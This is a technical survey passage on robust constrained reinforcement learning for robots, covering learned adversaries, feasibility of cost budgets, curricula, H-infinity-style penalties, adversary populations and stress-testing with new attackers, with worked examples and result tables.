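A strong adversary can make the agent too cautious. Bossens's grid agents, for example, avoided the costly squares but never reached the goal. A strong adversary can also make the budget impossible to meet.

### When no policy can meet the budget

In the cooling machine, the adversary's strength is the highest failure probability it may choose. The table shows how the robust policy changes as this limit rises, and what the policy earns if $p$ is really 0.5:

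| Highest allowed $p$ | Probability of "cool" needed | Cooling at $p=0.5$ | Reward at $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.211 | 0.100 | 1.900 |
| 0.75 | 0.421 | 0.190 | 1.810 |
| 0.85 | 0.702 | 0.299 | 1.701 |
| 0.89 | 0.957 | 0.386 | 1.614 |
| 0.90 | impossible | – | – |

With $p=0.9$, even an agent that always chooses "cool" starts the cooling only a tenth of the time. Its discounted cooling is $2\times0.1/2.1=0.095$, just below the required 0.1. No policy can meet this requirement if $p$ is above about 0.895.

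The multiplier cannot settle in this case, because the shortfall is at least 0.0048 at every update. With a learning rate of 0.1, the multiplier grows by at least 1 every 2,100 updates. Mankowitz and colleagues update their multiplier from the estimated worst-case cost, so theirs would keep rising even if the agent were well within its budget under the nominal model. The cooling machine's agent would end up always cooling. At a $p$ of 0.5, it would cool four times as much as necessary, lose 16% of its reward, and still fail the worst-case requirement.

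Neural networks can fail more severely, because a large multiplier also makes policy updates large. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports an experiment without an adversary in which the agent faced an impossible constraint for 7.5 million steps and a feasible one for the last 2.5 million. The multiplier grew until the critic's error diverged and performance collapsed, so the agent could not benefit when the constraint became feasible.

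*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) proposed fixing this instability by passing the multipliers through a softmax function, so that the weights on the reward and all the constraints add up to 1. This limits the size of the updates, but if a constraint is impossible to satisfy, the weight on the reward can still shrink towards zero, leaving the agent little incentive to do the task. Bossens capped the multiplier at 500, which has a similar effect.

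A designer can check whether the budget is impossible to meet by training the agent only to minimise its worst-case cost, ignoring the reward. If the lowest cost it reaches is above the budget, the adversary is probably too strong. This test is exact for the cooling machine, but a neural network may have failed to find a safe policy that exists.

### Fixed limits and limits from data

The simplest way to control the adversary's strength is to set a fixed bound on its disturbances, such as a maximum force. The right bound varies enormously between tasks. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) used maximum forces from 0.0005 for a two-link pendulum to 600 for a four-legged robot walking through wind, in the simulator's units. They chose forces large enough to challenge the agent, but kept them small where larger ones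 made its policy collapse.

This procedure finds an adversary that the agent can learn from, but it ignores the disturbances that a real robot will meet. For a safety claim, the limit should be based on the worst disturbance expected in the robot's surroundings, such as the strongest gust. If the agent can't learn to withstand that, training may succeed with a lower limit, but the robot will still be unsafe in strong wind.

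A higher force limit does not always produce a more harmful adversary either. Zhai and colleagues trained agents with force limits from 1.3 to 5.8 and then tested them with changed body masses. On a single and a double pendulum, the performance of agents from ordinary adversarial training fell rapidly once the limit passed a certain point. The half-cheetah, which is harder to knock over, was hardly affected. The hopper's results rose and fell as the limit increased, which they attribute to the hopper being more likely to fail when pushed forward than backward.

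A designer with recorded data can calculate the limit instead, as Russel and colleagues did. Bossens used a formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average from a sample can be from the true average:

$$\psi_{s,a}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{2^{S}SA}{\delta}}$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $n(s,a)$ is the number of times action $a$ appears in state $s$ in the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics lie within the radius $\psi_{s,a}$ of the estimated ones for all states and actions at once.

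Suppose that half of the recorded attempts at cooling worked. With 18 attempts, the failure probability could be as high as 0.90 at 95% confidence, and no policy can meet the safety requirement. One more attempt lowers this limit to 0.89, and a policy can just meet the requirement. With 1,000 attempts, the limit is 0.55 and the robust policy earns 1.889 at $p=0.5$, close to the nominal policy's 1.900. Collecting more data can therefore make an infeasible budget feasible without weakening the safety requirement.

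The formula requires more data as the number of states grows. In a grid of 25 squares with four actions, at 90% confidence, reaching a radius of 0.5 takes 194 visits to each square-action pair. With 12 visits or fewer, the radius is above 2, the largest possible distance between two distributions, so the adversary may choose any next state. Rarely visited states can therefore make the whole problem infeasible, even if their dynamics are ordinary.

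The radius also accounts only for uncertainty about the system that produced the data. If a valve wears out after the data are collected, its new failure probability may lie outside the set, however many attempts the designer recorded.

### Adversaries that start weak or clumsy

A curriculum begins with an easy adversary and makes it harder as the agent improves. Bossens's learned adversary does this by starting at the nominal model. Another way is to raise the adversary's force limit during training. In Curriculum Adversarial Training, one version that Reddi and colleagues tested, the limit is zero for the first 40 of 200 iterations, then rises steadily to its maximum at iteration 160.

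Their own method, Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (QARL), leaves the force limit alone and varies how well the adversary aims. The adversary chooses each disturbance $w$ with a probability that depends on $J(s,w)$, the reward that the agent can still expect afterwards:

$$\nu(w\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\left(-\frac{J(s,w)}{\text{temperature}}\right)$$

Suppose one push would leave the agent with a reward of 10 and another with 8. The adversary picks the more harmful push 55% of the time at a temperature of 10, 88% of the time at 1, and almost always at 0.1. Economists call this behaviour bounded rationality, because the player favours better moves but still makes mistakes.

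QARL draws the temperature from a probability distribution and gradually lowers the distribution's mean from 0.05 to 0.001. It limits the size of each step and takes the step only if the agent's expected reward stays above a threshold. If the steps are too small, the adversary is still weak when training ends, and if they are too large, its behaviour changes faster than the agent can adapt.

Reddi and colleagues compared the methods on 15 simulated tasks with no cost budget. The table gives the average change relative to an agent that trained without an adversary, where robustness means reward under changed physical properties such as mass and friction:

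| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary at full strength throughout | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Full strength, with noise in the policy updates | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force limit rises on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force limit rises with the agent's progress | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | **+4.2%** | **+48.7%** |

The adversaries in the second and third methods also act through the agent's own motors, so these methods don't isolate the effect of a curriculum. The other three are more comparable. Of these, only QARL improved on full-strength training. Raising the force limit with the agent's progress made both measures worse, possibly because with full-strength training even a clumsy adversary pushes hard from the start, so the agent soon learns to recover.

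In another test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it. The robot trained with QARL learned to anchor one leg to the ground and walk with the others, and it withstood four times the wind force it had faced in training. Ordinary adversarial training did not produce a working gait.

A designer could adapt QARL's threshold to constrained agents by letting the adversary improve only while the agent stays within its cost budget. This would stop the curriculum before the budget became impossible to meet. Reddi and colleagues did not test this. The final policy would be safe only up to the adversary strength at which the curriculum stopped, which might be less than the robot needs.

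### Charging the adversary for its disturbances

A fixed limit lets the adversary push as hard as it can at every step. Control engineers often put a price on disturbances instead. In H-infinity control, a controller has to keep the total squared deviation $y$ in proportion to the total squared disturbance $w$, for every possible disturbance:

$$\sum_t\lVert y_t\rVert^{2}\;\le\;\rho^{2}\sum_t\lVert w_t\rVert^{2}$$

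The H-infinity norm of a system that starts at rest is the smallest $\rho$ for which the size of the deviation is always at most $\rho$ times the size of the push. In the one-dimensional system of Zhang and colleagues, under the controller that multiplies the state by 0.63 at each step, a constant push of 1 shifts the state by $0.15/(1-0.63)=0.405$. No other pattern of pushes has a larger effect for its size, so $\rho$ is 0.405 if the state itself is the deviation.

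To train against such disturbances, a program can set the adversary's reward to the squared deviation minus a penalty coefficient times the squared push. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019) uses a similar adversary, but its penalty grows with the size of the push, not the square. In the example, a coefficient above $0.405^2=0.164$ makes any push lower the adversary's net reward when the system starts at rest, but moderate pushes can still raise it when the system is already off balance. Below that coefficient, doubling every push quadruples the adversary's net reward, so it would push without limit. Adversarial RCPG also penalizes its adversary, but only for exceeding the allowed radius.

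Unlike a safety budget, an H-infinity condition permits more deviation when the disturbance is larger. It sets a fixed limit on deviation only if the total disturbance is bounded. In the example, if each push is at most 1 over 100 steps, the squared deviations total at most 16.4, which may or may not satisfy a given budget. *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2020) uses the H-infinity condition as the safety constraint while minimising a separate objective, but only for linear systems.

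Zhai and colleagues apply the same idea one step at a time with a dissipation constraint. It uses a function $F(s)\ge0$ that works like stored energy:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[F(s')\right]-F(s)\;\le\;\tfrac12\left(\rho^{2}\lVert w\rVert-\lVert r\rVert\right)$$

Under this inequality, the stored energy $F$ can rise only if the disturbance is large enough to account for the increase. Summing the inequality over an episode cancels all but the first and last values of $F$, so the total size of the reward signal $r$ is at most $\rho^2$ times the total size of the disturbance, plus $2F(s_0)$.

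The agent and the adversary both receive a penalty for breaking the constraint, in addition to their usual objectives. The agent learns to absorb disturbances, and the adversary loses its incentive to destabilise the system with a small push. Of two pushes that do the same damage, the larger one incurs the smaller penalty, so the adversary isn't penalised for using more force.

The theory fits the experiments poorly. Limiting $\lVert r\rVert$ makes sense if $r$ measures an error, but a running robot is supposed to earn a high reward. The theorem also requires $F$ to stay positive, but the program trains $F$ to match the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average. Because advantages average to zero, $F$ cannot meet this requirement.

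The method still helped in practice, though the tasks had no cost budget. Zhai and colleagues tested each agent with 100 combinations of body masses and counted those in which it failed less than 2% of the time. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the dissipation constraint raised this count from 20 to 38 on the hopper, but by only 3 to 5 on the other three bodies. On both pendulums, it also let the agent cope with stronger adversaries in training.

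*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) pairs a dissipation inequality with the condition that the state must never leave a given region. The second condition is closer to a safety requirement because a larger disturbance does not loosen it.

### The cost-to-disturbance ratio

Setting a price requires knowing roughly how sensitive the system is. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, avoid this by having the adversary maximise a ratio, in a method called CoDRA:

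$$\frac{\text{expected discounted cost}}{\text{expected discounted squared disturbance}}$$

"Cost" here means the control error that the agent minimises, such as the squared angle of a pendulum. It serves as a negative reward and has no budget limit.

Suppose a push of 1 leads to a cost of 10 and a push of 2 to a cost of 30. An ordinary adversary would choose the larger push, but the ratio of cost to squared push size drops from 10 to 7.5, so this adversary chooses the smaller one. If the larger push knocked the pendulum over and raised the cost to 50, the ratio would be 12.5 and this adversary would choose the larger push.

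An adversary maximizing the ratio as written would do best by hardly pushing at all. The pendulum starts slightly off balance, so there is some cost even without a push, and dividing that cost by a tiny disturbance gives an enormous ratio. In their code, Lee and Lee add 1 to the denominators of the updates to keep them away from zero, which is roughly the same as adding 1 to both the cost and the disturbance in the ratio. This also removes the advantage of tiny pushes. They acknowledge that the method has no formal H-infinity guarantee.

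They trained each method 20 times on a single and a double pendulum, with adversary forces of up to 2.5 and 5. For testing, they replaced the adversary with a constant sideways force. These are the average costs for the double pendulum:

| Constant force | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (ordinary adversary) |
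| 6, outside the training range | 7.29 | 8.01 (ordinary adversary) |

At a constant force of 4, CoDRA's pendulum fell in 8% of episodes, compared with at least 54% for the five main alternatives. At a force of 6, which is 20% beyond the training limit, CoDRA lost most of this protection. Its pendulum fell in 78% of episodes, and the difference in cost from ordinary adversarial training was only marginally significant. A constant force is also easier to withstand than a well-timed one, so a well-timed force could cause more falls than these tests did, even within the training range.

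In the mass tests, which had no disturbing force, Lee and Lee halved or doubled the masses of the two links. CoDRA had trained only with fixed masses, but it had the lowest cost in eight of the nine combinations, lower even than domain randomisation, which had trained on the whole range. The exception was a light lower link with a heavy upper one, where CoDRA's cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for an agent trained with random action replacement. Averaged over all nine combinations, CoDRA's advantage over training with random forces was not statistically significant.

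### The loss of undisturbed reward

The single pendulum gave a less favourable picture. These are Lee and Lee's average costs, where lower is better:

| Training method | No disturbance | Force of 6 | Worst masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | **11.78** |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Ordinary adversary | **0.59** | **28.48** | 21.85 |
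| Random action replacement, $\alpha=0.1$ | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Action blending, $\alpha=0.1$ | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Without disturbances, CoDRA's cost was about three times that of ordinary training, although the difference from the best method was not statistically significant. Blending raised the average cost thirteenfold and did not protect against the strong force. On the double pendulum, however, CoDRA's cost without disturbances was about a thirtieth of that of ordinary training.

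Reddi and colleagues also report both gains and losses. They don't say whether an adversary was present when they measured performance, but they describe the drops of 6% to 18% as losses of nominal performance. Pinto and colleagues had earlier reported higher average rewards on four bodies tested without disturbances. All these results come from unconstrained tasks.

An adversarially trained policy can't outperform the best possible policy in the undisturbed simulator. If it earns more reward there than an ordinarily trained policy, ordinary training must have stopped short of the optimum. On the double pendulum, training with random forces alone also lowered the cost in the undisturbed simulator, so part of the benefit probably comes from practice at recovering, which any disturbance can provide.

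A cost budget makes it harder to avoid losing some undisturbed reward, because a robust policy has to leave a margin for disturbances. The cooling machine loses 15% if $p$ may reach 0.89, compared with 5% at 0.75. Among trained agents with safety constraints, SAC-RIS lost almost nothing, but Liu and colleagues' car lost about 40% in the circle task.

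## Which disturbances does a learned adversary miss?

Training prepares the agent only for disturbances that the adversary produces, however strong the adversary is. The adversary can miss a dangerous disturbance because it cannot produce it, because it never finds it during training, or because the disturbance matters only in states that the agent no longer visits. These gaps have different remedies, and closing one can leave the others open.

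### Disturbances the adversary can't produce

An adversary that pushes a robot's torso can imitate wind or a heavy load, but not a slippery floor or a slow or failed motor.

Suppose the braking cart has trained against an adversary that can push it towards the wall, cutting its deceleration from 4 to 2 m/s². The cost counts collisions, and the budget is 0.05 per run. At speed $v$, the trained policy starts to brake at a distance of $v^2/4$, the last moment at which it can withstand the push. On the real cart nothing pushes, but the brake responds $\tau$ seconds late. The cart covers a distance of $v\tau$ before it slows down, so it hits the wall if:

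$$v\tau+\frac{v^2}{8}>\frac{v^2}{4},\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad v<8\tau$$

With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the cart stops safely from 2 m/s but collides every time it approaches at less than 0.8 m/s. A stronger push in training would lower this 0.8 m/s threshold but not to zero, because the braking distance that the agent learns from pushes grows with the square of the speed, while the distance lost to the delay grows only in proportion to the speed.

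Combinations of disturbances can expose failures that no single kind causes. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal that had performed well in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. Their adversary could change the speed commands by up to 0.5 m/s, falsify the robot's measured orientation by up to 3°, and push its feet with up to 15 N. No single disturbance made the robot fall, but any two together did. Testing each disturbance separately would therefore have suggested that the controller was safe. The experiment measured falls and had no cost budget.

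### Attacks that training doesn't find

Gradient training makes small changes to the adversary's current attack and keeps the ones that do more damage. It can therefore settle on an attack that no small change improves, even if a completely different attack would do far more damage.

Suppose a robot has to cross a plank 1 m wide, with a budget of 0.05 falls per crossing and a reward for staying near the middle. The wind can shift the robot by up to 0.4 m to either side, so an agent that aims for the middle is always safe. But if the adversary starts by shifting the robot 0.4 m to the left, the agent learns to aim 0.4 m to the right and ends up in the middle. It would now fall if the wind shifted it more than 0.1 m to the right. An adversary that maximises falls has no gradient to follow towards that wind, because small changes to its current wind cause no falls. If it does switch sides, the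 agent may learn to aim left and forget how to handle the old wind.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar wind example, without a budget, to explain why one adversary may not be enough. The usual adversary network outputs either one push per state or random pushes around a single average, so it can't represent a strong, steady wind that is equally likely to come from either side.

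They tested this by training several agents, each with its own adversary, and then swapping the adversaries. Agents trained against one adversary earned high rewards against it but did very badly against adversaries from other runs, although all the adversaries had the same disturbance bound. The reward at the end of training was therefore misleading. Agents trained against three adversaries generally did well against adversaries from other runs too. These tests measured only reward.

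Random tests can miss attacks that a learned adversary finds. Shi and colleagues commanded a simpler simulated controller to walk forward at 0.4 m/s on flat ground. The robot did not fall in 1,000 trials with four kinds of constant, random or sudden pushes, but a learned adversary with the same limit of 100 N in each direction made it fall every time. They also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot, using joysticks that controlled both pushes and steering commands. Only three succeeded, and the fastest needed 4.0 seconds on average. A learned adversary needed 1.38 seconds, even though the researchers limited it to five changes per second and withheld the joint measurements.

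Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, found the same difference with a simulated humanoid. Their adversary could alter sensor readings, actions, joint torques and the settings of the joint controllers, within the same limits as the random disturbances. The table shows how often the robot completed its task:

| Training | Random disturbances | Learned attack |
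|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Learned adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The adversary received a penalty for each step on which it attacked, so it learned to leave the robot alone on flat ground and attack when the robot was about to climb stairs. Random disturbances cover the same range but rarely produce such a sequence at that moment. The 95.7% is less conclusive, because Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether they trained a new adversary against the finished policy. They measured success and falls, but not a cost budget.

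### States that neither player visits

A cost budget can cause the adversary to miss disturbances, because the agent learns to avoid places where it has failed. Suppose a delivery robot often tips over on a ramp early in training. The multiplier rises, and the agent learns to take a longer route. Training then produces no data from the ramp, so the agent doesn't learn to balance there and the adversary doesn't learn which pushes would tip it over. The measured cost stays within the budget until a blocked corridor forces the robot onto the ramp.

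An inaccurate cost critic can cause the adversary to miss a rare event even in states that the robot visits. Suppose the adversary can give the robot either a hard shove, which always causes a stumble with a cost of 1, or a light nudge at the top of a staircase, which has a 1% chance of causing a fall with a cost of 500. The expected cost of the nudge is 5, well above a budget of 2.

If the adversary tries the nudge 100 times, there is a 37% chance that the robot never falls. In that case, the critic estimates a cost near 0 for the nudge, and the adversary switches to the shove. It then rarely tries the nudge, so the estimate stays wrong. The program measures a cost of 1, so the agent seems to be within its budget and the multiplier falls. The adversary would have to try the nudge 299 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

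*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) shows how much an attack depends on its model of the cost. The attack estimated the safety constraint from demonstrations of safe behaviour, then falsified the observations of safety-trained controllers for simulated cars and drones. With this estimate, the average cost per episode ranged from 68.8 to 267.1 across the four tasks. With a scrambled version of the constraint, the attack caused only 22% to 71% as much cost. Scrambling is much cruder than an ordinary critic's errors, so these results don't indicate how much cost an adversary would miss with a typical critic.

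An agent can also behave very badly when an opponent puts it in unfamiliar states. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated humanoids that had trained against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker for 20 million steps. The new blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker.

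The runner usually fell without any contact. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, it won 99% of games against the same adversary, so its own reaction to the strange posture was causing the falls. Blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of games, so the adversary had to find the particular unfamiliar postures that confused the runner. The study measured win rates and did not measure a separate cost.

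Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Turning Safety into Competence* that an agent can stay within its cost budget against its training opponents and exceed it against a new one. In their simulated game, two four-legged robots race to opposite ends of a field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers played agents from nine methods against one another. Agents trained with CPO avoided safety violations in 65% of games, and those trained with PPO-Lagrangian did so in 69%.

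These results measure safety directly, but they don't isolate the effect of unfamiliar opponents, because Wu and colleagues don't report how often the same agents violated safety against their training opponents. Their own method, which trains the agent together with a learned safety filter, avoided violations in 90% of games. Adding the filter to already trained PPO-Lagrangian agents raised those agents' rate to 91.5%, but they still won far fewer games.

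### Retraining on the attacks

Once an attack succeeds, a designer can add it to the agent's training. Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the blocker that had beaten it, and that blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a new blocker trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first one had. The new blocker instead lay in the runner's path and tripped it. Retraining seems to have removed the runner's weakness to confusing postures but left it open to physical obstruction.

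The retrained runner also lost its ability to play against an ordinary blocker. Mixing ordinary games into the retraining prevented most of this loss, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%.

Shi and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a controlled test. They first trained a walking robot with random pushes within 45° of straight forward or backward. An adversary then made the robot fall by pushing it to the left. After retraining on that attack, the robot withstood pushes to the left, but a second adversary could still make it fall by pushing it to the right. Retraining on the second attack made the robot more resistant to pushes in both directions.

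The competition controller gave a better result. During retraining, the learned adversary replaced the usual random disturbances 5% of the time. The share was small because frequent attacks can make a robot too cautious. A new adversary then failed to make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5° instead of 3°. The robot followed speed commands almost as well as before, with average errors changing by at most 0.008 m/s on four kinds of terrain.

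The result probably differs from the humanoid game because the adversaries had different amounts of control. A blocker controls a whole body, while the adversary of Shi and colleagues could make only small, gradual changes to a few signals and forces, which leaves fewer weaknesses to find after the first retraining. Their method still usually finds only one kind of attack per run, and they acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed to find every weakness. They also didn't attack the robot's 208 measurements of terrain height, so errors in those could still make the robot fall.

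### Populations and diversity

Training against several adversaries at once makes it harder for the agent to forget an attack. Vinitsky and colleagues start each adversary from a different random network. They pick one at random for each episode, and each adversary learns only from its own episodes. All the adversaries receive the negative of the agent's reward, so they differ only by chance. On the plank, a population with one left wind and one right wind would force the agent to aim for the middle.

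One study trained simulated robots against one, three or five adversaries that added disturbances to the robots' commands. On the hopper, the average reward under unfamiliar friction was 472 without an adversary, 913 with one and 1,598 with three. The advantage of three adversaries over one was smaller on the other two robots. On the half-cheetah, the gain over ordinary training was 8.1% with three and 1.3% with one. On the ant, it was 12.5% with three and 10.2% with one.

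The hopper's robustness peaked at three adversaries and roughly declined as the population grew to eleven. Vinitsky and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant, so each member of a larger population had less data to learn from. They suspect this caused the decline but did not test it separately. They also don't know why populations work. The agent may be learning to handle a true mixture of attacks, or a larger group may be more likely to contain one strong adversary. *DiffFP* (2025) lists similar drawbacks of populations, including extra computation, sensitivity to the adversaries' settings and members that have not trained long enough.

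Results from a fighting game are also mixed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained new opponents against fixed policies in *Street Fighter*. Policies from population methods were harder to beat than one trained in the single-player game, but the algorithms still did not reliably produce a policy that a new opponent could not exploit. Like the study by Vinitsky and colleagues, this one had no cost budget.

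When the agent has a cost budget, averaging the cost over the population of adversaries can hide a dangerous one, just as averaging over actuator faults can hide a brake failure. The multiplier should therefore respond to the most harmful adversary, or each adversary should have its own multiplier.

Designers can also give adversaries different goals instead of relying on chance. Shi and colleagues changed the weights in the adversary's reward to produce one attack that made the robot fall, another that made its body hit a front leg, and a third that overloaded a knee motor. This suits an agent with several budgets because designers can train a separate adversary to cause each kind of unsafe event.

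Choosing adversaries only for variety is less reliable. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) compared ways of choosing opponents in a game between pursuers and evaders. Choosing them for varied behaviour gave a coverage score of 52% on both sides, while random choice gave 59% for pursuers and 58% for evaders. Pursuers also won slightly less often when opponents were chosen for variety (37.3% of games, compared with 41.0%). Adversaries that visibly behave differently from one another may still miss disturbances that matter for safety.

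*TCRL* does not search for an attacker. For each state, it calculates which actions the agent might take if its observations were wrong by up to a set amount. It then trains a cost critic as if the agent took the highest-cost one at every step. In four constrained tasks, *TCRL* reports costs up to 190.77 times lower than those of existing methods under attacks that persist and grow over time.

This evidence is useful because it concerns cost, but the method applies only to false observations. The critic also learns from recorded states, so it has no data on a ramp that the agent avoids. As printed, the critic's training target uses the lowest-cost action instead of the highest-cost one. This is probably a misprint, because the worst-case cost is defined as a maximum, but a program that used the printed target would underestimate the danger.

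None of these remedies lets the adversary apply a new kind of disturbance. If adversaries can only push the braking cart, even a hundred of them will not show what happens when its brake responds late.

### Testing against a new adversary

The most direct check is to freeze the finished agent and train a new adversary against it from scratch. This can be quick, since only one side is learning. The attack on the humanoid runner took about eight hours on four processor cores and less than 3% of the steps used to train the runner. *UACER* (2025) and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) both test their agents this way, but their adversaries are trained only to lower the reward.

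For a constrained agent, the new adversary has to be trained to raise the constraint cost. Shi and colleagues also trained an adversary to minimise the robot's own reward. It made the robot follow speed commands badly but never made it fall. A designer who used only this adversary would have concluded that the robot was robust.

Even a well-aimed attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case cost. If $\hat\nu$ is the adversary that training found, then:

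$$J_c(\pi,\hat\nu)\;\le\;\max_{\nu}\,J_c(\pi,\nu)$$

If the cost under the tested attack exceeds the budget, the worst-case cost does too, so one successful attack proves that the agent is unsafe. If the cost under that attack is within the budget, the worst-case cost could still be far over budget. Repeating the same attack only measures its own cost more precisely. In the tests of Shi and colleagues, 1,000 trials without a fall imply, at 95% confidence, that those pushes cause a fall at most 0.3% of the time. The learned adversary, with the same force limit, caused a fall 100% of the time.

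Training several new adversaries from different starting points tightens the bound. If each run has a 10% chance of finding a particular weakness, ten independent runs would still all miss it 35% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to find it with 95% probability. Runs with identical settings may not be independent, because they can all fail for the same reason.

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the settings that produced the strongest attack on one agent were often ineffective against another, so they recommend varying the attacker's settings as well. An agent can look robust only because the tester copied settings from an earlier paper. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. Their attackers falsified observations and lowered the reward,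 so the same test has not yet been done on a cost budget.

Restarts work only if each run has some chance of success. If the adversary can't delay the brake, more runs won't reveal the cart's weakness to delays. If test episodes always start in the usual place, the delivery robot may never reach the ramp. A better test would include kinds of disturbance absent from training and start some episodes in states the agent has learned to avoid.

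Pitting an agent against existing opponents is a weaker test than training new ones to beat it. Wu and colleagues estimated how exploitable each method was from its worst result against the nine methods in their tournament. The strongest opponent's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 11 percentage points against their own method, and by 54 to 75 points against the others. But none of these opponents had trained specifically to beat the finished agent, so a new one could do better.

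An upper bound on the cost requires a calculation that covers every allowed disturbance, like the simulated fallback in ISAACS.

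## Do the constraints hold under unseen disturbances in simulation?

What a test in simulation can show depends on how far its disturbances are from those in training. There are four levels:

- **Training adversary:** the agent faces the opponent it trained with, under the same disturbance bound.
- **New strengths:** the disturbance is of the same kind but a different size, such as a larger force or a pole mass that training skipped.
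- **New parameters:** the test changes a physical quantity that training held fixed, such as friction after training with varied masses.
- **New kinds:** the disturbance acts by a different route, such as a delay after training with pushes.

Suppose the braking cart was trained against an adversary that could weaken its brake by up to half, so it again starts braking $v^2/4$ from the wall.

| Test | Disturbance | Result |
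|---|---|---|
| Training adversary | Brake at 50% strength | Stops in time |
| New strength | Brake at 40% strength | Hits the wall at any speed |
| New parameter | Healthy brake, cart 50% heavier | Stops in time |
| New kind | Healthy brake that responds 0.1 seconds late | Hits the wall below 0.8 m/s |

The levels measure distance from training, not difficulty, so the cart copes with extra weight but not with a slightly weaker brake.

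Passing a test against the training adversary shows little more than that training worked. The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues did well against their own adversaries but badly against others with the same bound. Tests with disturbances of new strengths measure how much margin is left beyond the bound. The cart has none, because its policy uses everything the bound allows. Tests with new parameters and new kinds of disturbance show whether training against one error also protects against errors the designer did not foresee. These tests are closest to the situation of a deployed robot.

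### R3C and the worst of three simulators

Mankowitz and colleagues tested new strengths. Their method, R3C (robust return, robust constraint), has no learned adversary. The designer picks three values of one physical parameter, including the nominal one, and sets up a simulator for each. The agent always acts in the nominal simulator, but at every step the program also computes where the same action would have led in the others. It then updates the two critics separately:

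$$\text{reward target}=r+\gamma\min_i V_r(s'_i),\qquad \text{cost target}=c+\gamma\max_i V_c(s'_i)$$

Here $s'_i$ is the next state in simulator $i$. The lowest reward and the highest cost can come from different simulators, so R3C amounts to having separate adversaries for reward and cost, each choosing from three simulators.

The experiments used six tasks from the Real-World RL Suite, a set of simulated control problems with built-in safety constraints. Each constraint limits the average cost per step.

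| Task and constraint | Limit | Parameter | Values in training | Range of test values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart swings up a pole, which must not rotate too fast near the top | 0.115 | Joint damping | 0, 0.005, 0.01 | 0.0025–0.035 |
| Same | 0.115 | Slider damping | 0.001, 1.7, 1.9 | 1.0–2.6 |
| Same | 0.115 | Pole mass | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.05–0.8 |
| Two-legged walker with a limit on joint speed | 0.1 | Thigh length | 0.225, 0.20, 0.17 | 0.148–0.21 |
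| Same | 0.1 | Torso length | 0.3, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.42–0.57 |
| Four-legged robot with limits on joint angles | 0.7 | Shin length | 0.25, 0.625, 0.70 | 0.85–1.2 |

Thirty-nine of the 55 test values lie outside the training range, so most of the test is extrapolation. The longest shin is almost five times the nominal length.

Mankowitz and colleagues first confirmed the problem by training an ordinary constrained agent on ten tasks and then changing the physics. Larger changes led to larger constraint violations and lower reward.

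They then compared R3C with versions that take the worst case only for the reward or only for the constraint. All versions have a constraint and a Lagrange multiplier. The table gives results for two underlying learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, averaged over all tasks and test values. The excess is how far the average cost per step is above the limit, or zero if the agent is within it.

| Worst case taken for | D4PG: reward | D4PG: excess | DMPO: reward | DMPO: excess |
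|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Constraint only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both (R3C) | **734** | **0.10** | **752** | **0.10** |

Taking the worst case for the reward barely improved safety, while taking it for the constraint cut the excess over the constraint limit by nearly 40%. R3C also earned the most reward, so on these tasks making the constraint robust did not lower performance in the changed simulators.

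R3C reduced the violations but did not remove them. An excess of 0.10 is about 100 unsafe steps over the limit in a 1,000-step episode, and in five of the six tasks the limit is only 100 to 115 steps. Some of this excess was probably unavoidable, because there may be no policy that can meet the limit with shins five times too long.

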